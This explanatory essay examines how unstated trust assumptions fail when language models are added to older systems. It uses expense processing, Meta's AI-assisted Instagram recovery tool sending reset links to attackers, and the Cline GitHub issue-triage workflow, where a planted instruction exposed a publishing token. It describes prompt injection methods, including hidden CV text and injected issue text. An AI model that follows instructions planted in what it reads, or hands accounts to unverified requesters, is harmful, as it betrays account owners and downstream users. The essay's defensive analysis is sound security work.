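# Trust assumptions that fail when language models are added to older systems

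## What older systems take for granted, and how a language model differs from a parser or a clerk

A trust assumption is a fact, or a check by someone else, that a system relies on without verifying it. A payroll program relies on the personnel office to have hired the people on its list, and a judge relies on lawyers to have read the cases they cite. Most systems rely on many such assumptions, and few are written in any manual because people have little reason to document a check that a competent person makes anyway.

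A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations have added language models to older systems, including those of help desks, software release pipelines, office suites, law practices and clinics. In some of these places, a person or a piece of ordinary code had been catching errors that no rule mentioned. When the model took over the visible work of reading or drafting, nobody caught those errors any more, though no one had decided to stop checking for them.

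### Why most trust assumptions go unwritten

"Trust assumption" is a term from security requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must guarantee. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) defines trust assumptions as "explicit or implicit choices to trust a domain to behave as expected". A domain here is any real-world element that an analyst could count as part of the system, such as a user, a printer or an office door. The paper's example of an implicit choice is trusting the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. Most analysts leave the compiler out of a security analysis, but Ken Thompson showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture how one could insert hidden entrances into the applications it translates.

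A security analyst who wanted to leave nothing out would have to consider every atom in the universe, as Haley and colleagues remark. Any argument that a system is secure therefore assumes at least that the omitted parts will do no harm. The analyst can still state that assumption and give reasons for it. If a firm has never stated that it relies on its clerks to query odd receipts, it has no stated assumption to re-examine when it changes who reads them.

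Unstated assumptions cause problems when a system changes in this way. *Assumption-Driven Design* (Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw, 2018) draws on its three authors' decades of reviewing other people's designs as analysts at the US National Security Agency. They often trace defects in a finished design to a change made without regard for an unstated assumption, usually one that nobody had considered. Their example is a company that adds wireless access to a closed, wired network. Outsiders could not easily listen to or insert traffic on the wired network, so the designers could assume that only the company's own machines saw it. Adding radio makes that assumption false, even if the servers and access rules stay the same. The paper lists eight supporting assumptions behind the old network's acceptable level of risk and recommends that the designer recheck all of them.

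### One expense claim and three readers

Suppose a firm repays its employees' travel costs. The employee fills in a form with a date, an amount and a purpose, and attaches a photograph of the receipt. The firm then has to turn the form into a line in the payment file. It might use a form parser, a program that checks whether an input has the permitted format and picks out its parts. It might instead use an accounts clerk, or a language model instructed to read the claim and write the line.

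| What arrives | Parser | Clerk | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About forty" in the amount field | Rejects the form | Reads the figure off the receipt, or asks | Returns 40.00 |
| A receipt for a sandwich and a coffee, total 412.00 | Accepts it, since 412.00 is a number | Suspects a lost decimal point and asks | Returns 412.00 with a tidy description |
| No receipt, because the upload failed | Rejects the form, if the rules require a file | Asks for the receipt | May return a merchant and a date all the same |

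The model's column shows what can happen, and a capable model will often do better. It may well question the sandwich receipt, especially if its instructions mention implausible receipts. But someone has to think to write that instruction, which is unlikely when the assumption behind it was never written down.

A parser's strength is its grammar, an exact description of the inputs it accepts, and it rejects everything else. Engineers call this failing closed, because the result is a refusal whenever the mechanism cannot do its job. Parsing is also a deterministic check, a test in ordinary code that gives the same result on the same input every time. Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, have generalised this approach into a rule that a program should recognise the whole of an input before processing any part. They point out that every program that takes input contains a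 recogniser of some kind, even if nobody designed one. Programmers who scatter the tests through the rest of the code tend to believe that data is safe when it isn't.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a further reason to prefer refusal as the default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission case by case usually causes a wrongful refusal, and people complain about those. But if a mechanism tries to list what to forbid, a mistake lets something through, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. The parser in the expense office visibly rejects "about forty". It accepts the sandwich without an error because its grammar doesn't cover plausibility, which the firm relied on the clerk to check.

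It is hard to tell from a written procedure how much a clerk adds to it. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) uses a recording of a clerk and a supervisor in the accounting office of a large corporation, made in the summer of 1979. The office had a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers, based on matching each invoice with the purchase order and the receiving department's record of delivery. One day a past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving department had marked all eight items as delivered, but the paid file held invoices for only two others, and the supplier maintained that the new invoice was the last, so the supplier had apparently delivered four items without billing for them.

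The clerk solved the problem by noticing that the invoice for item 8 was a second page without a first. Its $117 sales tax did not fit item 8 alone, so the lost page must have listed the four missing items, and the firm had already paid for them. The supervisor had the clerk ring the supplier, offer to pay the outstanding invoice and ask for page one. The procedure includes no step for inferring a lost page from a tax total. Suchman concludes that office workers construct orderly records from messy cases, and that a designer who treats the procedure as the whole of the work leaves people to exercise judgement outside the system, before the data goes in. She offers this single episode as a preliminary study, but it is enough to show that an automated version of the seven steps would have lacked the clerk's judgement.

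In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay, the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe a related habit, which they call an interruption reflex. When something feels wrong, people stop and reconsider, and a junior worker who is unsure asks the boss. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that this is not reliable. In the 1990s and 2000s, a telephone fraudster posing as a police officer talked fast-food managers into strip-searching their own staff.

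A clerk is also slow and accountable. A clerk who processes a few dozen claims a day can approve only a few dozen bad ones before a colleague has a chance to notice, whereas software processes as many as the firm sends it. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026), a fault that appears once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in the largest deployments. The clerk is accountable because their initials are on the record, and they can lose their job for approving a false claim. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for the entity to which a computer system grants permissions, and call it the unit of accountability. They use "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule is meant to give people a moment to exercise judgement. The clerk's initials are a sign-off, a person's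 formal approval of a document or action, and everyone who handles the claim later takes them as evidence that the clerk checked it. Software can keep the sign-off but remove the point at which a person would have checked the claim.

### Why a model answers when it has nothing to go on

The third row of the table is based on an experiment. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images in twenty categories without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of a kind common in evaluation work, most models did so in 90 to 100% of cases. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers note that a failed upload can have the same effect, and nothing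 in the output reveals the failure. Stronger models have since replaced those tested, so the rates may have changed.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of why this happens in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the right answer. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it, and prove that the two differ in average loss by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, that quantity is close to zero, and training hardly favours using the image. An expense form partly gives the answer away, because "Taxi from the airport" already narrows the amount a good deal. Ordinary training data also contain no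 blank or mismatched images for which the correct response is to say so, so training never rewards the model for declining.

Ahmed and colleagues then supplied the missing examples. They retrained ten models, in fifteen variants, on questions paired with the right image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong one, and trained them to refuse whenever the image did not support the question. Before retraining, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45 and 88% of the test items with blank or wrong images. Afterwards they did so for between 3 and 18%, and never for blank images. The remaining unsupported answers were mostly to genuine images of the right kind that were not the one in question. In an expense office, such an image would be somebody else's receipt. The retrained models also rejected some good images, with the share ranging from 3.5 to 25% across four training runs of one model.

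So the readiness to answer anything is largely a product of training, and different training can reduce it. In the meantime it matters because, as Ahmed and colleagues observe, whoever checks an invoice field, if anyone does, has usually not seen what the model was given. The 412.00 in the payment file looks the same whether the model read it or made it up. Even if the model is accurate on average, the firm can't rule out invented figures by testing a few receipts in advance, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, as Microsoft notes.

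### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The expense form is one, because the employee can type anything into it and the payment system will act on the result. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply there. Complete mediation requires the system to check the authority for every access to every object, and its designers to distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Least privilege requires that each program and person get only the permissions the task needs, which limits the harm from accidents and attacks.

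Present-day systems usually attach permissions to a credential, such as a password, key or token, and the credential scope is the set of actions it permits. Reading claims and writing one line per claim needs only a narrow scope. Many firms will have given the clerk a wider one, perhaps including the power to issue payments, because it was convenient and the clerk was sensible. They then relied on the clerk's good sense to prevent actions that a narrower scope should have blocked. A model that inherits the clerk's login can take those same actions but lacks the clerk's good sense.

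A system can check every access and still fail if it checks the wrong party's permissions. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran the company's compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write files in the directory where it was installed, so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

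The operating system had checked the access and allowed it. The code that wrote the output had also been correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's words, "it became wrong when we added home files license", meaning the permission to write in the home directory. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. A program that has authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it is a confused deputy.

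Hardy considers several patches and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. It could refuse all names in the directory, but someone might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy favours capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the customer's own file, and the company gives it another for the statistics. This works without any judgement from the compiler because there are no bare file names left to misuse.

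### Prompt injection, and why the database remedy does not carry over

The text that a model receives is its prompt. In the expense office, the prompt would contain the firm's instructions, followed by the text of the claim and the receipt. If the receipt includes a sentence addressed to the software reading it, the model may act on that sentence. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A clerk who found such a sentence on a receipt would find it odd and would probably show it to someone.

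The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and recalls the older problem of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Careless programmers used to build a command by pasting a user's input into it, so a suitably worded input became part of the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (8 December 2025), a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who signs as David C argued that the resemblance misleads people who know the older problem well. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command, whatever it contains.

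A language model has no mechanism for separating instructions from data. Its whole input is one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its only operation is to predict the next token. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train the model to give priority to its instructions, or try to detect suspicious text. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder, but argues that they all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler, but in David C's view the designer of a system that uses a language model can only make the confusion rarer and limit the harm it does.

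The NCSC post argues from how the models work but doesn't prove that a cure is impossible. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that no equivalent cure will come. Schneier and Raghavan call the problem unsolvable in one passage, but in another they say they don't know whether anyone can build a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel and is immune. They separate this problem from the model's other failings, which seems right. They attribute overconfidence to choices in training, which fits the retraining results above, but say that resistance to injection would need fundamental advances in the science. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks. It adds that earlier surveys of web security generally took deterministic processing and clear trust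 boundaries for granted.

Misplaced trust can do more harm when the model is part of an agent, a language model connected to tools so that its output causes actions. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can directly use any of the agent's tools, and to constrain those tools with deterministic safeguards. He also cites a rule of thumb from a public exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, gives much the same rule, that a model should be trusted only as much as whoever wrote the least trusted text it reads. A model that reads employees' receipts should therefore have no more power than an employee, who can submit a claim but not approve one. NCC Group compares the model to an eager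 intern. A sensible firm would have a comptroller move money, not an intern, and in software ordinary code should do the comptroller's job.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it appears if the reviewer and the model are given different versions of a document. The reviewer may see the rendered text (the document as displayed) while the model receives the raw text (the document as stored). The raw text of a web page contains comments and formatting codes that a browser does not show, and a word-processor file can contain white text on a white page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to pass the application. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model may also receive the hidden sentence. A reviewer who checks the rendered text in good faith may therefore miss part of what the model acted on.

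### Four questions to ask of a failure

Security engineers try to anticipate such trouble with a threat model, a structured account of what a system protects, from whom, and what can go wrong. They often build it from a data-flow diagram and a checklist such as STRIDE. After a failure, they can ask a shorter set of questions: what the system relied on, who or what supplied it, what replaced that supplier, and how the gap was discovered.

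Hardy's compiler is a test case that involves no language model. Tymshare relied on customers being unable to write to the billing file. The operating system enforced this until the compiler was given permission to write to the directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company discovered the problem when its billing records were gone. In the expense office, the firm relied on a clerk to question a sandwich listed at 412.00, then replaced the clerk with a model that produces a well-formed line. It is harder to say how the firm would discover this gap. The overpaid claimant may not mention it, the payment file contains nothing irregular, and the firm may never find out unless an auditor goes back to the receipts.

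## Account recovery at Instagram: who checked the email address

When someone asks to reset a forgotten password, an online service has to decide whether that person owns the account. Instagram, Meta's photo-sharing service, usually relies on an email address or phone number that the owner entered earlier, while logged in. It sends a link there containing a long random code that works once and soon expires, and anyone who opens the link can choose a new password. Opening the link shows only that the person can read the owner's messages, not who they are, but most accounts need no further proof.

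Emailing a recovery link works only if the service chooses the address. If the requester types in an address and the service sends the link there, opening it shows only that the requester can read mail at that address, not that they own the account. The program that sends the link must therefore compare the typed address with the stored one and refuse if they differ. This deterministic check takes a line or two of ordinary code.

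The rule also shuts out some real owners, because a thief who gets into an account usually changes the stored address at once. In *Class Action Complaint*, a lawsuit against Meta over Facebook accounts, Isgur (2024) alleges that thieves replaced her email address and phone number in June 2023, so she could not complete Meta's automated recovery steps. She says she reported the theft from her partner's account and wrote to Meta's headquarters, but got no answer.

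To let such an owner back in, a service needs evidence that does not depend on the stored address. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) mentions a device the owner usually uses, a familiar location, and an optional selfie video. Location is weaker evidence than the video because a requester can disguise a location far more easily than a face. A service with good evidence of this kind can reasonably accept a new email address, so a request to use one is not suspicious in itself.

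### The abuse from April to May 2026

Meta launched an AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish", and said it could reset passwords and typically responded in under five seconds. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

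On 5 June 2026 Meta wrote to state attorneys general about a fault in High Touch Support, its account recovery tool for Instagram. The copy sent to Nebraska, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), describes an "AI-assisted" tool that people locked out of their accounts could ask to email them a reset link. The system did not properly check that the address they gave was the one on the account, and it sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account when it should have rejected the requests. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone.

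Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, dates the abuse from 17 April to 31 May. It may have begun earlier. The technology site 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026). Meta gives 31 May as the date of discovery. Instructions began to circulate on several Telegram channels the same day, the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reported. That weekend, pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts, and it* (2026).

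Misdirected links went out for about six weeks before Meta noticed. One likely reason is that each theft looked like a successful account recovery. The owners knew something was wrong, but people who had lost accounts said in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* that they had no way to take the problem to a human. The thieves also had reason to keep quiet, because many wanted short usernames to resell. The group that published the method put the resale value of the names it had taken at more than half a million dollars.

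### How many people, and in which countries

Meta's breach report to the state of Maine listed 20,225 people affected, 30 of them Maine residents. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta reported 37 people affected in that state and said it had counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the total an upper bound, because some of those users may have been owners recovering their own accounts. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* instead presented it as a minimum, reporting "at least" 20,225.

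Isaac and Tan (2026) reported a larger number from internal Meta documents in their New York Times article, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. They wrote that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts, and that thieves breached 20,000 of them and changed more than 3,500 usernames. The 20,000 figure matches the Maine total. The other 14,000 may be accounts on which someone triggered a reset but could not log in, though Isaac and Tan do not explain the difference.

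Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) presents the total as American, but the form on the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) page has only a box for the "total number of persons affected (including residents)", with no country specified. A rough calculation gives reason to doubt that the total is only American. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants, or 1% of the US population, and 67 of the people Meta counted lived there. If the thefts were spread evenly across the country, the national total would be about 6,700, a third of what Meta reported. Adding Canada at the same rate would raise it only to about 7,500.

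The thefts were probably not spread evenly across states, since thieves went after valuable usernames and prominent accounts, which may be concentrated in places such as California and New York. Meta had also started its login help in the United States and Canada, which makes it less likely that many victims were elsewhere. The total may well include people outside the United States, but the public filings do not confirm this.

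### What two-factor authentication stopped

Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication, which requires an extra login code, protected accounts. Quartz (2026), following the news site TechCrunch, wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass it, and Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* reported the same. According to Krebs, the hackers who had released a video of the method said it failed against every account with two-factor authentication on. Meta's letter supports the hackers' account.

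Engadget cleared up most of the disagreement in a correction on 10 June. Attackers could request a password reset for a protected account but could not take it over, because the login page still required the second factor even though the recovery tool did not. A reporter who saw a reset go through on a protected account could easily have mistaken that for a complete bypass.

Meta's count of 20,225 accounts cannot confirm this independently, because the company included only accounts without two-factor authentication. The hackers' statement is better evidence, since people advertising a method of theft have no obvious reason to understate what it can do.

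The login page could stop a thief because its check was separate from the recovery tool's. If the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, the page required something the thief did not have, whatever the recovery tool had already accepted. But Meta let each user decide whether to turn it on, and about 20,000 of those whose passwords the tool reset had not.

### A persuadable chatbot or a missing comparison

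Most journalists and security researchers blamed the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that many others remain and nobody can block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this work. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, objected that Meta had let the bot skip the entire recovery process. He added that the episode hardly counts as prompt injection. That seems right, since the attackers asked for a service that Meta offered and received it without having to hide an instruction in a document.

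Meta, by contrast, wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was "a bug in a separate code path". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, likewise told the New York Times that some internal back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Suppose Meta had used a more careful model but still had not compared the addresses. An attacker would give the model a username, a new email address and a claim to be the owner. A real owner whose address a thief had replaced would write much the same thing. Even a careful model could not tell the two apart unless the system also gave it the stored address or some other evidence of ownership. It could refuse every such request, but it would then be applying the server's rule less reliably than the server would.

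That unreliability matters because an attacker can try again. If a model wrongly agrees with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that wrongly agrees once in 100 times, on average, has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but ordinary code would enforce that limit, not the model. A more suspicious model would have slowed the thefts and perhaps made them easier to notice, but Instagram could not have relied on it to prevent them.

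With the same model, a server that compared the addresses would have refused to send a link to an unknown one, even if the model had accepted every false claim it received. This supports Meta's account of the immediate cause.

The result depends, however, on when the server compares the addresses. Krebs and Schneier both describe videos in which the chatbot first linked a new address to the account, then sent a code there and offered a password reset. According to Meta's letter, the system simply sent a reset link to an address that did not belong to the account. If the videos are accurate, a check during the reset could have come too late, because the thief's address might already have been on file and would have matched. The server would also have had to demand proof of ownership before adding an address. Meta has not publicly reconciled the two versions.

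Entering the code in the videos proved only that the attacker could read their own email. A reviewer who just checked for a verification step would have found one, but nothing linked that step to the account's owner.

Meta's distinction between the tool and the "separate code path" is also weaker than it sounds. Meta writes in the same letter that it disabled the tool, "removing the vulnerable code path from production", so the faulty path was at least closely tied to the tool. If the tool worked as intended, its designers meant it to accept an address from a stranger and trusted other code to reject a wrong one. A single test with a wrong address would have shown that this trust assumption was false. Meta does not mention such a test in the letter.

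A server check was the missing safeguard, but the chatbot's critics have identified why its absence did so much harm. Anyone who was locked out could use the chatbot, and Meta had connected it to a function that could give away an account. This made the system a confused deputy. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed a narrower design, in which the function that sends reset links would accept only addresses the owner had set securely beforehand, and the chatbot would have no access to the secret codes in the links. Someone who tricked the chatbot could then do little worse than make it send the owner an unrequested email.

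Schneier's doubts apply more strongly to owners like Isgur, for whom the stored address is useless. Comparing two addresses cannot verify these owners, so someone or something has to weigh the selfie video, the device and the location. If a language model makes that decision, the account's security depends on how good the model's judgement is.

### Would a person have checked?

The Next Web wrote that a human support agent would have verified the requester's identity before changing the address. That comparison is partly hypothetical, because for many Instagram users the chatbot replaced a slow automated process rather than a careful human agent. Krebs quotes another security site that called Instagram's human support "notoriously poor" and said recoveries took weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Isgur alleges that Meta had gutted its support staff in the layoffs of late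 2022 and early 2023.

The old process had the opposite problem of keeping owners out, so Meta had good reason to make recovery easier. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general wrote to Meta about a rise in account takeovers on Facebook and Instagram (National Association of Attorneys General, *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call On Meta To Protect*, 2024). According to their figures, cited in Isgur's complaint, New York received 73 complaints about takeovers in 2019 and 783 in 2023, and Vermont's rose by 740% in a single year.

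In December 2025 Meta reported that the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year, and it repeated the claim after the thefts. The company did not publish the underlying rate, or how often it gave an account to the wrong person. Judging a recovery process requires both numbers, because asking for less proof can raise the success rate.

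Human support staff can also fail to check who is calling. In July 2025 Clorox, the American household products maker, sued its technology contractor Cognizant in a California state court over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that an attacker phoned the help desk Cognizant ran for it, posed as an employee, and persuaded staff to reset passwords and login protections without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox says it had given the desk a verification procedure, quotes from the calls in its complaint, and puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant answers that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it was not responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity. The fraud Clorox alleges is of a familiar kind. The Next Web reports that thieves of Instagram usernames used to bribe phone company insiders to transfer a victim's number.

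Meta's tool should therefore be compared with a help desk that sometimes breaks its rules. Clorox says help desk staff ignored a rule they had been given, and Meta says its software failed to apply a rule the company intended it to follow. The same safeguard would have worked in both places: a reset function that runs only if the system has a record of a successful identity check, no matter who or what is asking.

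Human help desks do limit how quickly attackers can exploit a weakness, because their staff, like the expense clerk, can handle only so many requests a day. At Instagram, anyone who learned of the missing comparison could exploit it at any hour, and thieves got into as many as 20,000 accounts in six weeks. But the number of accounts does not measure the harm, since Clorox attributes its entire loss to a handful of calls.

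### The repair and what followed

Meta said in its June letter that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the abuse and cancelled every unused reset link that the faulty path had produced. It also put all potentially affected accounts behind a security check and told users to reset their passwords. It promised that before relaunching the tool, it would make the system check the address against existing account information before starting any reset. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. By 12 June, Meta was sending users a notice that it had fixed the bug. In the notice, Meta describes a fault in "our account recovery system", never mentions AI, and warns that thieves may have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the stolen ones.

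Some reports contradict this timetable. Stone announced on Monday 1 June that Meta had fixed the problem, but on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Some of those members were selling stolen names, which gave them a reason to say so. Android Authority reported that developers claimed Meta had removed only the button that opened the support chat and had left the server functions behind it exposed. Meta's letter contradicts this, but if the developers were right, an attacker would no longer have needed the chatbot, which would strengthen the case that the decisive fault lay in the server.

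Meta kept offering automated support. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". In September 2026, Meta's *Customer support* page still advertised password resets by the assistant and still described help for logged-out users as starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. The page does not indicate whether High Touch Support has returned. The public filings are Meta's own notifications, and no regulator's finding confirms or corrects the company's account of a bug in a separate code path.

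## Public bug reports read by software release automation: Cline

Open-source projects choose to deal with strangers, whereas Instagram's recovery tool had to because its users had lost their logins. These projects publish their source code and let anyone report a fault in it, often on GitHub, a website for hosting and discussing code. Such a report, called an issue, has a title and a body of free text, and anyone with a free account can file one. Projects allow this because users run into faults on machines, and with files, that the developers have never seen.

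This openness carried little risk because an issue did nothing until someone read it. If a stranger filed a report telling the maintainers, the people who run a project and can change its code, to hand over their passwords, it would sit in a list until a maintainer closed it. Projects assumed that submitted text had no effect until a maintainer acted on it, and this seemed so obvious that few projects probably wrote it down.

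### What a release pipeline can do

Most software projects automate the steps that turn source code into something people can install, such as fetching other packages, running tests and uploading the result. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, works. Maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists commands and names the event that starts them, such as a change to the code, a scheduled time or a new issue. When that event occurs, GitHub runs the commands on a machine set aside for the job.

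Publishing also requires a credential. The finished package goes to a public registry such as npm, which serves JavaScript developers and accepts uploads from anyone with a valid token for the project. GitHub stores the token as a secret and supplies it to the release workflow. Anyone else who gets the token can publish under the project's name. The damage can spread quickly because many machines fetch new versions automatically and an npm package can include a script that runs during installation.

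Traditionally, workflows ran only fixed commands, so a stranger's issue could start a workflow but not determine what it did. The well-known exception was an attack similar to SQL injection, which was possible if a maintainer had pasted an issue's text into a command, and developers know how to prevent it. But when a workflow passes the issue to a language model that can use tools, a stranger no longer needs such a mistake, or even valid code. As Wang and colleagues point out, the stranger only needs to influence which actions the model takes.

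### From a triage bot to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in their editors or from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that had Claude, Anthropic's language model, analyse each new issue and write a first response. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled it. The maintainers wanted to spend less time reading issues, but having a person read them had prevented a stranger's text from triggering commands directly.

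In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw in late December and reporting it on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to the security address Cline advertised. Khan then emailed a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February, but received no reply beyond a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The workflow had continued to use a language model to answer public bug reports for 39 days after Khan first reported the flaw.

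The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the stores that carry Cline's editor extension. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier publishing token. Cline said it had also checked all releases since 21 December, found no unauthorised ones, and concluded that users did not need to do anything.

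At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used one of those tokens to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program to npm. The program was identical to the previous release, but the package also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with broad access to the computer it runs on. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

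That was close to the package's normal traffic. A report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Whoever published the release did not have to lure anyone, because people and build machines fetched it as they would any other version. The number of people affected was probably smaller than the number of downloads.

Cline called the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as malicious code. Likhith, whose company sells tools for detecting such releases, argues that OpenClaw would give an attacker lasting access, and mentions a serious flaw in its older versions. But the script fetched the latest version, so that flaw should not have affected new installations. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack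 targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. That seems a fair judgement of what happened, though nobody had agreed to install an agent that can run commands and read the whole disk.

The damage could have been much worse, because Khan found that the same flaw could expose the tokens used to publish Cline's editor extension, which Cline says has more than five million installations. Cline successfully revoked those tokens on 9 February, and the editor extensions were not affected.

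### How firmly the flaw is tied to the theft

Cline accepts that the flaw existed and exposed the npm token. In its post-mortem, Cline describes getting the token through the flaw as something an attacker could do, then reports that a third party used the token. Khan had shown that the first step worked in a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt. Khan says the tests never touched the real repository.

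There are signs that somebody else attacked it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction from public GitHub archives, dates a suspicious issue to 28 January and attributes the theft with "high confidence" to one account. The account, whose name imitated that of GitHub's automation, closed the issue, changed the title to "user error", and opened and closed more issues over the next three days. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release workflow failed several times in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as the trace of a publicly available attack tool. The anonymous email was sent after that, and the release followed a week later.

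None of these traces shows the token leaving Cline's systems. Khan writes that the person behind the release "presumably" exploited the same issue, and the AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly". The order of events makes the triage workflow by far the most likely source, and no public account proposes a specific alternative. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible for the theft.

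### Why the token still worked

The second failure did not involve a language model. When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong npm token. It took the absence of active tokens on npm's token page for the organisation as confirmation that the exposed token was gone, but the page did not list tokens of that kind. Trying the old token on npm to see whether it was rejected would have been a better test. The audit of past releases had a similar weakness, because it could show that nobody had yet published with a stolen token but could not rule out that someone had one.

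Trusted publishing was already available as an alternative to stored tokens. Under this method, a build pipeline authenticates to the registry with a short-lived credential, so there is no lasting token to steal. Likhith reports that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and lacked the usual signed record of where it was built. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the difference within 14 minutes. Likhith's account is hard to reconcile with Cline's statement after the incident, reported by The Hacker News, that it had updated its publishing to support pipeline identity, which suggests that it had relied on tokens at least in part. Either way, npm still accepted a long-lived token, and Endor Labs warned that maintainers who adopt trusted publishing must also turn off publishing by token.

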